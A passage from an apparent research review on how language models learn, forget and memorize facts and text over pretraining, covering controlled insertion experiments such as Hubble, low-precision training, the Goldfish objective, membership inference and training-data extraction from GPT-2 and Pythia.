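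Ten exposures are probably far too few for reliable recall. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) inserted invented facts at controlled rates into the training data of models with 360 million parameters, then tested the models with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose steeply up to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000.

A model can also lose correct recall of a fact later in training while keeping a gain in log probability. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes models that learned one fact after another. In 54 cases a model eventually failed every held-out question about an earlier fact, although the likelihood of the earlier statements typically stayed above its original level. Even a return to the starting level does not prove that nothing is left. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), recall of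 old facts collapsed and then came back while the model trained only on new facts, so some trace of the old facts must have survived in the parameters.

### What made a difference

The table gives the fitted values for the checkpoints at about 500 billion tokens, using test sentences taken from the passages.

| Model | Sequences per step | Wording of the ten exposures | Share of gain lost per tenfold time ($a$) | Tokens until the gain is gone ($\tau$) |
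|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 2,048 | identical | 0.25 | 105 billion |
| OLMo-7B | 2,048 | paraphrased | 0.21 | 234 billion |
| OLMo-7B | 128 | identical | 0.31 | 2.8 billion |
| OLMo-7B | 128 | paraphrased | 0.31 | 2.8 billion |
| OLMo-1B | 2,048 | identical | 0.24 | 40 billion |
| OLMo-1B | 2,048 | paraphrased | 0.26 | 13 billion |

The larger model gained more from each exposure, even when both models were trained with the same learning rate. By these estimates, it also kept the gain for longer. This fits the counting studies, in which larger models answered more questions about rare facts.

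The checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than the one trained on 170 billion. It forgot slightly more slowly, but only because the learning rate had fallen by then. The advantage disappeared when Chang and colleagues gave all three checkpoints the same learning rate. They suggest that long pretraining improves factual recall by providing more exposures to more facts, rather than by making the model better at learning.

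Later checkpoints may even learn less when the new text comes from an unfamiliar field. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, trained OLMo checkpoints further on medical abstracts, with invented passages from the same collection inserted ten times. Later checkpoints learned less about the invented subjects and lost more on general benchmarks. Each layer of a model mixes many stored vectors in different proportions, and the researchers found that later checkpoints rely on fewer of them. New facts may therefore keep overwriting the same few vectors. When the researchers raised the activity of little-used vectors, the final model learned more and forgot less. Their main setting used a learning rate about four times that of OLMo-7B at the end of its original training, so ordinary pretraining may not show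 the same decline.

Cutting the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128 shortened $\tau$ from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion, a factor of 37. Most of that drop occurs because each step with the small batch covers one-sixteenth as much text. Measured in steps, $\tau$ fell only from about 25,000 to 11,000. But a fact's spacing in the corpus is measured in tokens, so a developer who uses small batches needs the fact to recur more often. Chang and colleagues compared only two batch sizes, and they reset the optimizer for the small-batch runs, which made the early steps unstable.

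The experiment's evidence that varied wording helps is weaker than Chang and colleagues suggest. In OLMo-7B, identical repeats produced larger jumps than paraphrases but were forgotten faster, so the gains were similar by the end of the run. Chang and colleagues take this as a reason why removing duplicates from a corpus improves models. But paraphrases were not forgotten more slowly with small batches or in the 1B model at this checkpoint. The two conditions also used different passages, so some of the difference may come from the facts themselves. Experiments with synthetic biographies give much stronger evidence that varied wording helps.

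### When frequent exposure is not enough

Fading can't be the only reason for a threshold. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text in different proportions. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of them, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Exposures to the same biography were about 170 million tokens apart, a much shorter interval than any threshold in the table, although the models in the table are far larger.

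Accuracy rose abruptly once biographies passed a critical share of the training text. In runs of 32 billion tokens, a 410-million-parameter model had close to zero accuracy when biographies made up 30% of the text and 80% accuracy when they made up 40%. Below the critical share, the training needed to reach a given accuracy grew at least exponentially as the share of biographies shrank.

Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. To minimize average loss, a model must use each extra bit of capacity where it reduces that loss most. Storing a rare fact reduces the average less than improving predictions on ordinary web text does. Storing the biographies becomes worthwhile once they appear often enough, or once the model is large enough to have capacity left after learning the more useful patterns.

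This account implies that a model can memorize more people after a developer deletes a random part of the biographies, if the total amount of biography text stays the same, because the remaining biographies then appear more often. Gu and colleagues confirmed this. Whether a model learns a given fact therefore depends partly on how much other material competes with it.

### The same text in coarser arithmetic

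Two models can train on the same text in the same order and still differ in the rare facts they learn. Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which takes less time and energy when the numbers have fewer digits. Developers train large models with 8-bit numbers, and recent methods use 4-bit ones. Developers usually judge these methods by validation loss, the average prediction error on text held out of training.

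Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, trained small models from scratch with 16-bit arithmetic and with NVFP4, a 4-bit format from the chip maker Nvidia. The text described invented people, each of whom appeared between 1 and 256 times. For each model, the researchers plotted recall against the base-2 logarithm of the number of exposures. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average horizontal distance between the two curves, measured at recall levels from 20% to 80%, the exposure multiplier is

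$$m=2^{\bar\Delta}$$

Trained on biographies alone, the 4-bit model needed 1.32 times as many exposures as the 16-bit model to reach the same recall, though its validation loss was only 0.5% higher. Trained on biographies mixed into web text, it needed 1.52 times as many, and its loss was 2% higher. A fact that takes the 16-bit model 32 exposures would take the 4-bit model about 42 in the first case and 49 in the second. Some of the difference arises because the 4-bit model also answers the test questions in 4-bit arithmetic. When both models answered in 16-bit arithmetic, the multipliers were 1.26 and 1.30.

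Validation loss hides the difference because common facts supply most of the tokens in the average. In the biographies-only experiment, people who appeared 256 times accounted for half of the tokens that state facts, and both models had learned those facts. For people who appeared one to four times, 4-bit training raised the loss on the facts by 0.67 to 0.85. The average increase was 0.32 when every fact counted equally, but 0.04 when facts were weighted by frequency. Including tokens that state no fact, such as the standard phrases in every biography, reduced the average increase further. In the web-text experiment, the validation text contained no biographies.

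Part of the harm from rounding errors comes from Adam, the kind of optimizer most developers use. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large its gradients usually are. Rounding errors inflate this estimate, so every step shrinks. If the errors were as large as the ordinary variation between batches, each exposure would move the parameters only $1/\sqrt2$, or 71%, as far. The errors also add random movement to the parameters. In a test with artificial noise twice as large as the 4-bit errors, this random movement caused about two thirds of the harm. A higher learning rate amplifies the random movement along with the useful signal, and did not reduce the harm in the experiments.

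Lu and Zhang also tested an adapted version of Nvidia's published method, which keeps some calculations at higher precision. When models trained only on biographies, it closed 60% of the gap in loss but only 42% of the gap in exposures. The models all had fewer than 100 million parameters and trained on at most a billion tokens, and software simulated the 4-bit arithmetic. The size of the effect in production models is unknown, but similar loss figures would not rule out an effect.

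### Loss falls while recall collapses

Loss can be even more misleading when a model trains repeatedly on a small set of documents. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) continued training three existing models on current versions of about 9,200 Wikipedia pages related to 100 people and places. After every full pass through the documents (an epoch), they asked each model questions about each subject and scored how much of the right answer it gave.

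OLMo's average score rose from about 41% to 49% by the second epoch and then declined, while its loss on the documents kept falling. The researchers also trained the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, for 100 epochs on just the 100 main pages. Its loss fell quickly and levelled off, but its score peaked at 37–38% between epochs 3 and 5, then dropped to 20–23%, below the roughly 30% it had scored before this training. All the models showed little or no lasting improvement on subjects that had been rare in the corpus, even though each subject appeared in at least 1,000 documents.

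A model can lower its loss on repeated documents by learning their exact wording, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues' models did with the fact sheets. But the collapse may also reflect damage to the ability to answer questions, in which case a model might fail on questions about facts it still holds. Mousavi and colleagues started from models that had already learned to follow instructions, then trained them on plain documents. The Llama model's accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions fell from 50% to below 30% within ten epochs. The researchers also used batches of only two sequences and updated a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network, so the timing of the collapse is weak evidence about ordinary pretraining.

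### Facts with a head start

If gains accumulate, a model should need less further training on a fact that is already close to becoming its top answer. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) tested this in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, which means training the existing model further on a small, specialized set of examples. The model had to learn the identifiers of 800 terms in a standard list of symptoms and signs, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia, a loss of coordination.

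Before fine-tuning, the researchers sampled 50 answers for each term and counted the model as having latent knowledge of the term if at least one answer was correct. In the earlier example, the fact with a 1% probability would pass this test about 40% of the time, and the fact that had reached 11% would pass almost every time.

After 20 epochs, the model had learned 98.4% of the terms with latent knowledge and 69.7% of the others. Terms with latent knowledge took an average of 2.9 epochs to learn, and the others took 11.4. Latent knowledge remained the strongest predictor after the researchers controlled for how often the terms and codes appear in medical articles and how many diseases the list links to each term. The frequency of the term itself had no significant effect, probably because an article can discuss ataxia without giving its code.

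The researchers also fine-tuned the model on 400 codes from a second list, which names the functions of genes, and tested it on other codes from that list. Of 379 that it had got wrong at first, it gave 22 correctly at some point during training. These were mostly codes for which it already had latent knowledge. The fine-tuning text didn't contain these answers, so the model must have learned most of them in its earlier training, even though it had not given them as its top answer.

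The model lost some facts despite having latent knowledge of them. Of the 43 codes from the second list that it had known before fine-tuning, it got 24 wrong at least once during fine-tuning. It was about 90% less likely to lose a code at any given point if that code appeared in the fine-tuning examples.

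## The same text inserted up to 256 times: the Hubble models

Chang and colleagues followed each invented fact for only about 1,500 steps after its last exposure. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested what remains at the end of a full training run. They trained a family of models from scratch on web text to which they had added known numbers of copies of particular documents. The same number of copies left a strong trace in some models and almost none in others, depending on corpus size, model size and when in training the copies appeared.

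### Random numbers of copies

The core set has eight models, each with either 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and trained on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of English web text. The smaller corpus is the first fifth of the larger one. For each combination of model size and corpus size, the researchers trained a standard model on the web text alone and a second model on the same text with extra documents inserted.

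The extra documents included passages from old books and recent Wikipedia articles, biographies of invented people, chat logs, and questions with answers from public test sets. Each item appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with the number chosen at random. The copies were inserted at random points between ordinary documents and totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus. The models trained with these insertions did as well on general benchmarks as the standard models.

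The random draw allows causal claims. In a natural corpus, a text with 256 copies differs from a text with one in many other ways that could explain why a model can recite it. It may be a software licence or a famous speech, its wording may be simple, and other documents may quote parts of it. In Hubble, the passages with 256 copies resemble the passages with none, apart from chance differences, so if a model does better on the first group, the copies must be responsible. The passages with no copies also show how well a model can do by guessing.

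These comparisons depend on accurate counts, so Wei and colleagues first searched the web text for overlaps and removed 7,540 documents. They still missed a problem within one of their test sets, ELLie, which checks whether a model understands sentences that leave words out. Many ELLie items share their first sentence and differ only in the question that follows. The random draw put such items in different groups, so an item with an official count of zero could be nearly identical to one with 16 copies. The models with insertions got more than half of the zero-copy items right, while the standard models got almost none, and the researchers concluded that ELLie was useless for studying the effect of the count.

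### Corpus size, model size and timing

A passage inserted 256 times recurs about every 390 million tokens in the smaller corpus and about every 2 billion in the larger one. On nearly every test, the 8B model trained on the larger corpus had learned less from the same number of copies. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and recommend it to developers as a way to keep models from memorizing sensitive text.

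The experiment doesn't show why dilution works, because several things change together when the corpus grows. The model has longer to lose what it gained from one copy before it sees the next, more text competes for its capacity, and more training follows the last copy. The cause hardly matters here, since a list of either corpus's contents would include the same 256 copies.

The 8B models learned more than the 1B models from the same number of copies, and showed measurable effects with fewer copies. Among three models with about 1.2 billion parameters each but 8, 16 or 32 layers, the deeper, narrower ones memorized slightly more.

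The Hubble suite includes six more 1B models, trained on 100 billion tokens, that test the effect of timing by confining the copies to one half or one quarter of the run. The final model had not memorized the inserted text when all the copies came in the first quarter, but when they all came in the last quarter, it had memorized more than a model trained with the copies spread throughout the run. Comparing the two quarters isolates the effect of timing better than comparing either with the full run, because the copies were equally close together in both quarters, with a passage copied 256 times appearing about every 47 steps.

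Checkpoints saved during training show that the model with early copies did learn them. Its scores on Wikipedia passages inserted 256 times rose until the insertions ended, then declined over the remaining 36,000 steps.

The learning rate may explain part of this. It fell to a tenth of its peak over the run and was at or below about a quarter of the peak during the last quarter. Each late copy therefore changed the parameters less, but later text also did less to overwrite it. A run with a constant learning rate would help separate these effects from the effect of timing itself. The timing runs used only the smaller model size, and a larger model might keep more of what it learns early.

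An effect of training order is easy to miss. In earlier work, Pythia's developers predicted that models would be more likely to memorize text from late in training, but they found no such effect in their first experiments. According to Biderman, Khan and colleagues, later studies with better methods confirmed the prediction.

### Sixteen copies, several verdicts

Whether a model has learned a passage also depends on the test. Wei and colleagues compared the log probabilities a model gave to inserted passages and to passages it had not been trained on. For the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens, Wikipedia passages inserted 4 times had measurably higher log probabilities. The researchers also gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it produced the next 100 exactly. On that test, 4 copies made no measurable difference, and an effect first appeared at 16 copies.

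The two results are compatible. The first test averages small shifts over many passages, so it can detect an effect from 4 copies even if the model cannot recite any of the passages. Exact completion requires 100 correct tokens in a row. If a model got each token right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, of the passages.

The biographies show a similar gap. One describes an invented woman called Dora Sloan, from the United States, and lists her birthplace, university, date of birth, email address, occupation and a long identification code. To test whether a model knew where she had studied, the researchers used prompts that contained different amounts of the biography:

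| The prompt contains | What the model must supply |
|---|---|
| The whole biography except the university | The university, chosen from a list |
| Everything before the university | The university, chosen from a list or written out |
| Her name and nationality | The same |
| Her name only | The same |

The 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens was almost always right about biographies inserted 16 times when given the fullest prompts, but it did far worse when given only the person's name. Privacy auditors could therefore conclude that the model had learned these people's details if they used full prompts, or that it mostly hadn't if they used only names.

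The models reproduced some details of a biography more reliably than others. With only the name and nationality in the prompt, they generally found it harder to write out details from later in the biography. Email addresses were an exception, and the models could reproduce them with every kind of prompt. They could write out the identification code after the full preceding text but not after the name alone, which they tended to follow with a generic statement. Even when they had options to choose from, models given the name and nationality picked the correct occupation less than half the time, though they were nearly perfect on the other details of often-repeated biographies. Some correct answers required no copies, since the standard models, which were trained without the inserted biographies, could often guess a nationality from a name.

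In another pair of runs, GPT-4.1 mini reworded each copy of a biography while keeping all the facts. The 8B model trained on these reworded copies had an accuracy of 89% when it was given the whole surrounding biography and chose from a list, compared with 100% for the model trained on identical copies. But when given only the name, the model trained on reworded copies did better at high copy counts. The 1B model trained on reworded biographies could not write out the details at all.

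For the chat logs, Wei and colleagues tested whether the models could match a username to a character that had to be inferred from the conversation. In each conversation, two people played assigned characters, such as an amazing dancer who hates country music. The training text included the conversation under an invented username but left out the character's description. Given the username and ten descriptions, the models did about as well as guessing. Given the description and ten usernames, the best model chose correctly 34% of the time for chats inserted 64 times, compared with 10% for guessing.

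### Test questions and their answers

The models trained on 100 billion tokens did better on test questions they had seen once than on questions they had never seen, in PopQA (short factual questions), HellaSwag (choosing how a description of a scene continues) and PIQA (everyday physical common sense). One copy can be enough here, even though exact completion takes more, because when a model chooses between a few options and two are nearly tied, a slight rise in the probability of the right one changes the answer.

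Most of what the models learned applied only to the questions they were trained on. Training on part of a test set brought little or no improvement on the rest of it, apart from small gains on PopQA and some versions of HellaSwag.

The clearest example is WinoGrande, a set of sentences with a blank and two possible fillers, like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the ___ is too large." Most have a twin in which a small change, here from "large" to "small", reverses the answer. Wei and colleagues inserted only one sentence of each pair. The models then did worse on its twin than on sentences unrelated to anything they had trained on, probably because they had learned to fill the blank with "trophy", for example, whatever the last word was.

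The models also failed to carry the answers over to another format. Some WinoGrande items were inserted into the corpus as complete sentences, others as multiple-choice questions followed by the right answer. When tested on an item in the other format, the models did worse than on items that were not in their training data. For items inserted as multiple-choice questions and tested as sentences, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose, so knowing that the corpus contained 256 copies of these questions and answers would be a misleading reason to expect inflated scores.

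Reworded copies of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, didn't help either, and the models answered the original questions at chance level. This failure is weak evidence, because models at this stage could barely handle the exam. The standard 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens scored only 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

### Training that skips some tokens

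Developers can also change what the model learns from each copy. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe two open Swiss models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, that trained on 15 trillion tokens with the Goldfish objective. This objective leaves certain tokens out of the loss:

$$L=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{t} m_t\,\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Here $m_t$ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for every other token, and $M$ is the number of tokens that aren't skipped. The model still uses skipped tokens as context for later ones, but it isn't trained to predict them. A fixed calculation on the preceding 50 tokens determines whether a token is skipped, so the same tokens are skipped in every identical copy of a passage.

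When the model later recites the passage, it has to guess at each gap, and a wrong guess can make the rest of its output diverge from the original. If a passage has ten gaps and the model guesses each one correctly 60% of the time, it gets all ten right with probability $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. The gaps should interfere less with learning facts, because documents that state the same fact in other words have gaps in other places. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that the objective does not harm performance on ordinary benchmarks.

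The Hubble paper inserted book passages into the training data between 1 and 128 times, prompted the models with up to 5,000 tokens of each passage, and compared the next 500 tokens they generated with the original. Its main score is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, as a fraction of the original's length. For the 70B model with 500-token prompts and greedy decoding, the score was 0.178 for passages that were never inserted and 0.188 for passages inserted 128 times. In both cases, the longest unbroken run shared by the two texts was five to seven tokens.

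Far fewer copies were enough to produce exact completions in Hubble, but the training objective may not explain the whole difference, because Apertus also had a much larger corpus. One set of passages was inserted into its first 9 trillion tokens, where 128 copies are about 70 billion tokens apart. In Hubble's larger corpus, 4 copies are 125 billion tokens apart and 16 copies are 31 billion apart, so by this measure the Apertus passages were about as diluted as Hubble passages with only 4 to 16 copies. Apertus then trained on at least 3 trillion tokens of other text. The 70B model's size should have favoured memorization, but nobody can say how much the objective contributed without an otherwise identical model trained with the ordinary loss.

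Seeing the copies evidently changed how the model continued these passages, so its failure to recite them doesn't prove that it learned nothing. With greedy decoding, it often fell into repetitive loops, but its output became more varied as the number of copies increased. The ratio of distinct tokens to all tokens rose from 0.229 for passages with no copies to 0.313 for those with 128.

The models did memorize a few texts. Of 10,672 test passages, 22 scored 0.7 or higher, and all 22 came from works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution, which appear many times elsewhere in the corpus. Web copies of these works often break lines in different places. An extra line break can change which tokens are skipped in training, so the model can learn tokens from one copy that are skipped in another. These works also have far more copies than the others, which might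 be enough by itself to explain the memorization.

Among the best-memorized passages, those inserted in the first 9 trillion tokens scored higher than those inserted between 9 and 12 trillion. This is the opposite of Hubble's timing result, but the early and late sets contained different passages, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect one set may have been easier to memorize.

### Can the model reveal what was in its corpus?

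Membership inference runs the comparison in the other direction, from the model back to the corpus. The simplest method calculates the model's loss on a text and treats a low loss as a sign of membership. To measure how well a method works, researchers usually report its AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen training text gets a higher membership score $s$ than a randomly chosen text from outside the corpus:

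$$\text{AUC}=P\big(s(x_{\text{in}})>s(x_{\text{out}})\big)$$

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Hubble suits this test well because the random draw makes members and non-members alike. Earlier benchmarks often used older articles as members and newer ones as non-members, so a method could succeed by detecting differences in date. The table gives the AUC of the simple loss method for Hubble models trained on 500 billion tokens.

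| Inserted text | Model | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from little-read books | 1B | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Passages from little-read books | 8B | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Biographies | 1B | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Biographies | 8B | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MMLU questions | 1B | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
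| MMLU questions | 8B | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Detection is close to chance after one copy because a text's loss depends mainly on how predictable the text is. A plain passage that wasn't in the training data can easily have a lower loss than an odd one that was. If the losses of seen and unseen texts follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.54 means that one copy lowered the average loss by only about 0.14 standard deviations. An AUC of 0.73 corresponds to a drop of about 0.87 standard deviations.

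The AUC of 0.54 for book passages is partly due to chance differences between the two groups. The standard 8B model, which trained on none of the inserted passages, gives an AUC of 0.52 for the same groups, because the passages chosen to be inserted once happened to be slightly more predictable. More elaborate methods helped only a little. The best result for a single copy with the 8B model was 0.58, for MMLU questions.

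Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, had already found that detection was close to chance on Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. They attribute this both to the similarity between texts inside and outside the corpus and to training on a huge corpus with very few passes through it.

A stronger method accounts for how predictable each text is. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 small models, with up to a billion parameters, on random halves of a collection of web pages. About half of these reference models had therefore trained on any given page. The researchers used them to estimate the loss to expect with and without training on that page, then checked which estimate better matched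 the loss of the model under test. With 128 reference models per test, the method clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 for models that trained once on an amount of text suited to their size.

A model with 44 million parameters gave an AUC of 0.62 after one pass through its corpus. When a model of the same design made two passes through half of the corpus, for the same total number of tokens, the AUC rose to 0.74. Pages from late in training were also easier to detect, which is consistent with Hubble's timing runs.

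A page can leave a detectable trace in a model even when the model is very unlikely to reproduce its wording. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 pages that the method most confidently identified as members of one model's training corpus. Of these, 713 were members, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. They then estimated how hard it would be to make the model produce the next 50 tokens of each page from the first 50. Even the easiest of the 713 would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

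### One corpus, different random seeds

All of these comparisons change something that a developer controls. The random seed matters too, even when the corpus and settings stay the same.

Average benchmark scores hardly change when a model is trained again with new starting values and a new text order. *PolyPythias* found this for smaller models, and *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports it at 3 billion parameters. Three such runs had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, although their scores on one grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points.

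*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* also describes repeated training runs on a corpus with every exact copy of certain sequences removed. The number of removed sequences that a model could still complete was fairly stable across runs, but the specific sequences did not overlap much.

If each passage has its own chance of being learned, the number memorized can stay about the same from run to run while the set of memorized passages changes. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 passages, each with a 30% chance of being memorized in any run. Nearly every run will memorize between 270 and 330 of them, but a second run will memorize only about 30% of the passages that the first one did. Real passages differ in their chances, which makes the overlap larger, but whether a passage is memorized will still vary between runs if its chance is well away from 0 and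 1.

Hayes and colleagues found comparable instability in membership inference. For many training pages, the probability that the method would correctly identify the page as a member was close to 50%, and it varied by about 14 percentage points on average. Changing only the random seed that set the order of the text could change the result for such a page.

Wei and colleagues apparently trained each Hubble configuration once. Their averages would probably change little with another seed, because most rest on hundreds or thousands of items, and three further 1B models, each trained with only one kind of inserted text, closely matched the original on that kind. But if a Hubble model can complete a particular passage that was inserted 16 times, a model trained with another seed might not be able to.

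## Text repeated word for word after one or a few appearances

Hubble's largest model showed no measurable gain in exact completion from 4 copies of a passage, and an effect first appeared at 16. Yet five years earlier, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) had gotten GPT-2, a much smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters, to output strings of random characters that occur on just one page of its training data. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of web text. Researchers still disagree about whether a model can memorize text after a single exposure.

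### What GPT-2 recited

OpenAI had not released the training text, so Carlini and colleagues couldn't prompt the model with pieces of it. Instead they generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each and looked for memorized text among them. A third of the samples started from an empty prompt, another third did the same with extra randomness in the first 20 tokens, and the rest continued 5 to 10 tokens of ordinary web text.

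A model gives high probability to memorized text, but also to repetitive text such as "I love you" written many times. To separate the two, the researchers compared GPT-2's predictions with those of a smaller model, or with how much zlib, a standard file compressor, could shrink the text. Repetitive text compresses well, so a sample that GPT-2 predicts easily but zlib can barely shrink is a good candidate for memorized text. They ranked the samples in 18 ways and inspected 100 highly ranked samples from each ranking. With OpenAI's help, they confirmed that 604 of these 1,800 were memorized. Most were news, licences, error logs and similar material, but 35 contained random strings and 32 contained contact details.

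To express how rare a memorized string is, the researchers defined *k*-eidetic memorization, named after photographic memory. A string $s$ of length $N$ is extractable if some prefix $c$ makes it the model's most probable continuation:

$$s=\arg\max_{s':\,|s'|=N} f_\theta(s'\mid c)$$

It is *k*-eidetic memorized if it is extractable and at most $k$ examples in the corpus $X$ contain it:

$$\left|\{x\in X: s\subseteq x\}\right|\le k$$

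For GPT-2, an example is a whole web page, so a string that appears 300 times on one page and nowhere else still counts as $k=1$.

Carlini and colleagues list nine random strings, between 10 and 87 characters long, that each occur on a single page. The rarest appears 10 times on its page and the most common 311 times. Google's *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* (2020), a summary of the same work, adds that most of the personal details found in only one document appear several times in that document.

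GPT-2 also went through its corpus about 12 times, so even a string that occurs once would have had about 12 exposures, and the string that occurs 10 times had up to 120. The effective number may be lower, because a model that has just read a string can copy it from the preceding text and so learns little from the next repeat. Even so, none of the nine strings is evidence of learning from one exposure.

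To look more closely at the effect of repetition, the researchers used one page in the corpus that contained many links in the same format, each a different number of times. They gave three sizes of GPT-2 the beginning shared by all the links and drew 10,000 continuations from each model. If a model did not produce a link, they added the link's first six random characters to the prompt and used beam search, which follows several probable continuations at once.

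| Appearances on the page | GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) | Medium (345 million) | Small (117 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 359 | yes | yes | with help |
| 113 | yes | yes | no |
| 76 | yes | with help | no |
| 72 | yes | no | no |
| 64 | yes | yes | no |
| 56 | yes | yes | no |
| 51 (two links) | yes | with help | no |
| 35 | yes | with help | no |
| 33 | yes | no | no |
| 17 (two links) | no | no | no |
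| 8 | no | no | no |

Carlini and colleagues concluded that 33 insertions are enough for the largest model to memorize a link. With 12 passes through the corpus, that is about 400 exposures. The medium model's results don't follow the counts closely. Without help, it produced the links that appear 56 and 64 times, but it could not produce the one that appears 72 times even with help.

How much GPT-2 reproduced also depended heavily on the prompt. Under greedy decoding, it continued "3.14159" with 25 correct digits of π and "pi is 3.14159" with 799. It could not reliably reproduce any of the 273 memorized samples that began from web text when given the same short prompt, but it could reproduce nearly all of them when given the full text preceding the memorized part. The 604 confirmed samples are therefore a loose lower bound on what GPT-2 had memorized.

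### Predictable text and undercounted text

GPT-2 was trained on the same data repeatedly, so it is unsuitable for testing a single exposure. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, used Pythia instead. They sampled a million sequences from its training corpus and found that the 6.9-billion-parameter model had memorized about 9,000 of them, which meant it could produce 32 tokens exactly from a prompt of at most 32 tokens. They then searched about a tenth of the corpus for a 16-token piece of each of 2,500 memorized sequences.

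In 94% of cases, the piece occurred at least once per 5 million training sequences, or about 20 times in the whole corpus. The model seemed to have memorized the other 6%, roughly 150 sequences, after very few exposures. The researchers read these sequences and sorted them into four types.

| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | Program code in which a function that reads a value is followed by the matching one that sets it |
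| Variation | 21% | A Bible verse that also appears elsewhere with different spacing or punctuation |
| Induction | 17% | A table whose numbers rise by one in every row |
| Composition | 8% | A list of drug names followed by the abbreviations they suggest |

Some sequences that a model seems to memorize after one appearance are common texts that an exact search undercounts because their wording varies. For the others, the prompt already determines most of what follows. In the examples that Huang and colleagues print, a checkpoint saved before the model trained on the sequence could already produce it or a close variant. They conclude that memorization from a single exposure is probably an illusion.

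They also tested this directly by resuming training from a checkpoint and inserting one new 224-token passage into the first batch. Over the next 200 steps, they prompted the model with pieces from every part of the passage and recorded the longest exact continuation. At its best, the 6.9-billion-parameter model continued the passage for an average of 12 tokens, compared with about 5 when the passage's tokens were in random order.

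These conditions favoured memorization. The learning rate was about twice Pythia's at that point, and the passage made up one part in 128 of the batch. In Pythia's original training, with batches of about 2.1 million tokens, it would make up one part in 9,400.

The experiment used only 16 passages, so it shows what happens to typical text but can't exclude rare exceptions. If one passage in 10,000 were memorized after a single appearance, a large corpus would contain millions of them, and this test would almost certainly miss them all. It also included no model above 6.9 billion parameters, and larger models gain more from each exposure. For short texts, *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (2023) found ordinary sentences that a BLOOM model with about 7 billion parameters recalled perfectly after training on them once. The two findings are compatible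 because twelve tokens is about the length of a short sentence.

A model has less to learn before it can repeat text that resembles the rest of its training corpus. If it already ranks 30 of the next 32 tokens first, training has to change only two predictions before the model can complete the passage exactly, whereas for random characters it has to change nearly all of them. In Huang and colleagues' longer runs, where each passage recurred 20 or 40 times, models generally memorized longer stretches of ordinary text than of shuffled text. A control model that never trained on the passages correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens in the memorized stretches.

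Chang and colleagues found that later OLMo checkpoints gained no more log probability per exposure than earlier ones, while Huang and colleagues found that later Pythia checkpoints memorized longer passages. These findings may both be true. A later checkpoint already predicts ordinary text better, so the same gain in log probability can make more of a passage's tokens the model's top prediction. The Pythia comparison also started much earlier in training, after only 1,000 steps, when the model still had most of the language to learn.

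For further evidence, Huang and colleagues replaced a model's internal representation of one prompt token with the representation from an unrelated text while the model was reciting a passage. If the next recited token depended on that part of the prompt, it should have changed. Many tokens did not change, and depended instead on nearby words, as a closing bracket depends on an opening one. So a model can recite a passage while storing only part of it and filling in the rest from its general knowledge of language.

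An ordinary extraction test can't distinguish text the model stored from text it could have predicted anyway. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) criticizes earlier measures for this reason. The cleanest alternative is counterfactual memorization, the difference between how well models predict a text when they have trained on it and when they haven't. Measuring it requires training extra models, which takes too much compute for production systems, so the paper proposes a measure that needs only the finished model.

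### Text that seems forgotten

In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) examined highly complex sequences that appear only once in training. They report that some of these sequences seem forgotten but can still be recovered, which would mean that a single exposure has a more lasting effect than Huang and colleagues' test could detect.

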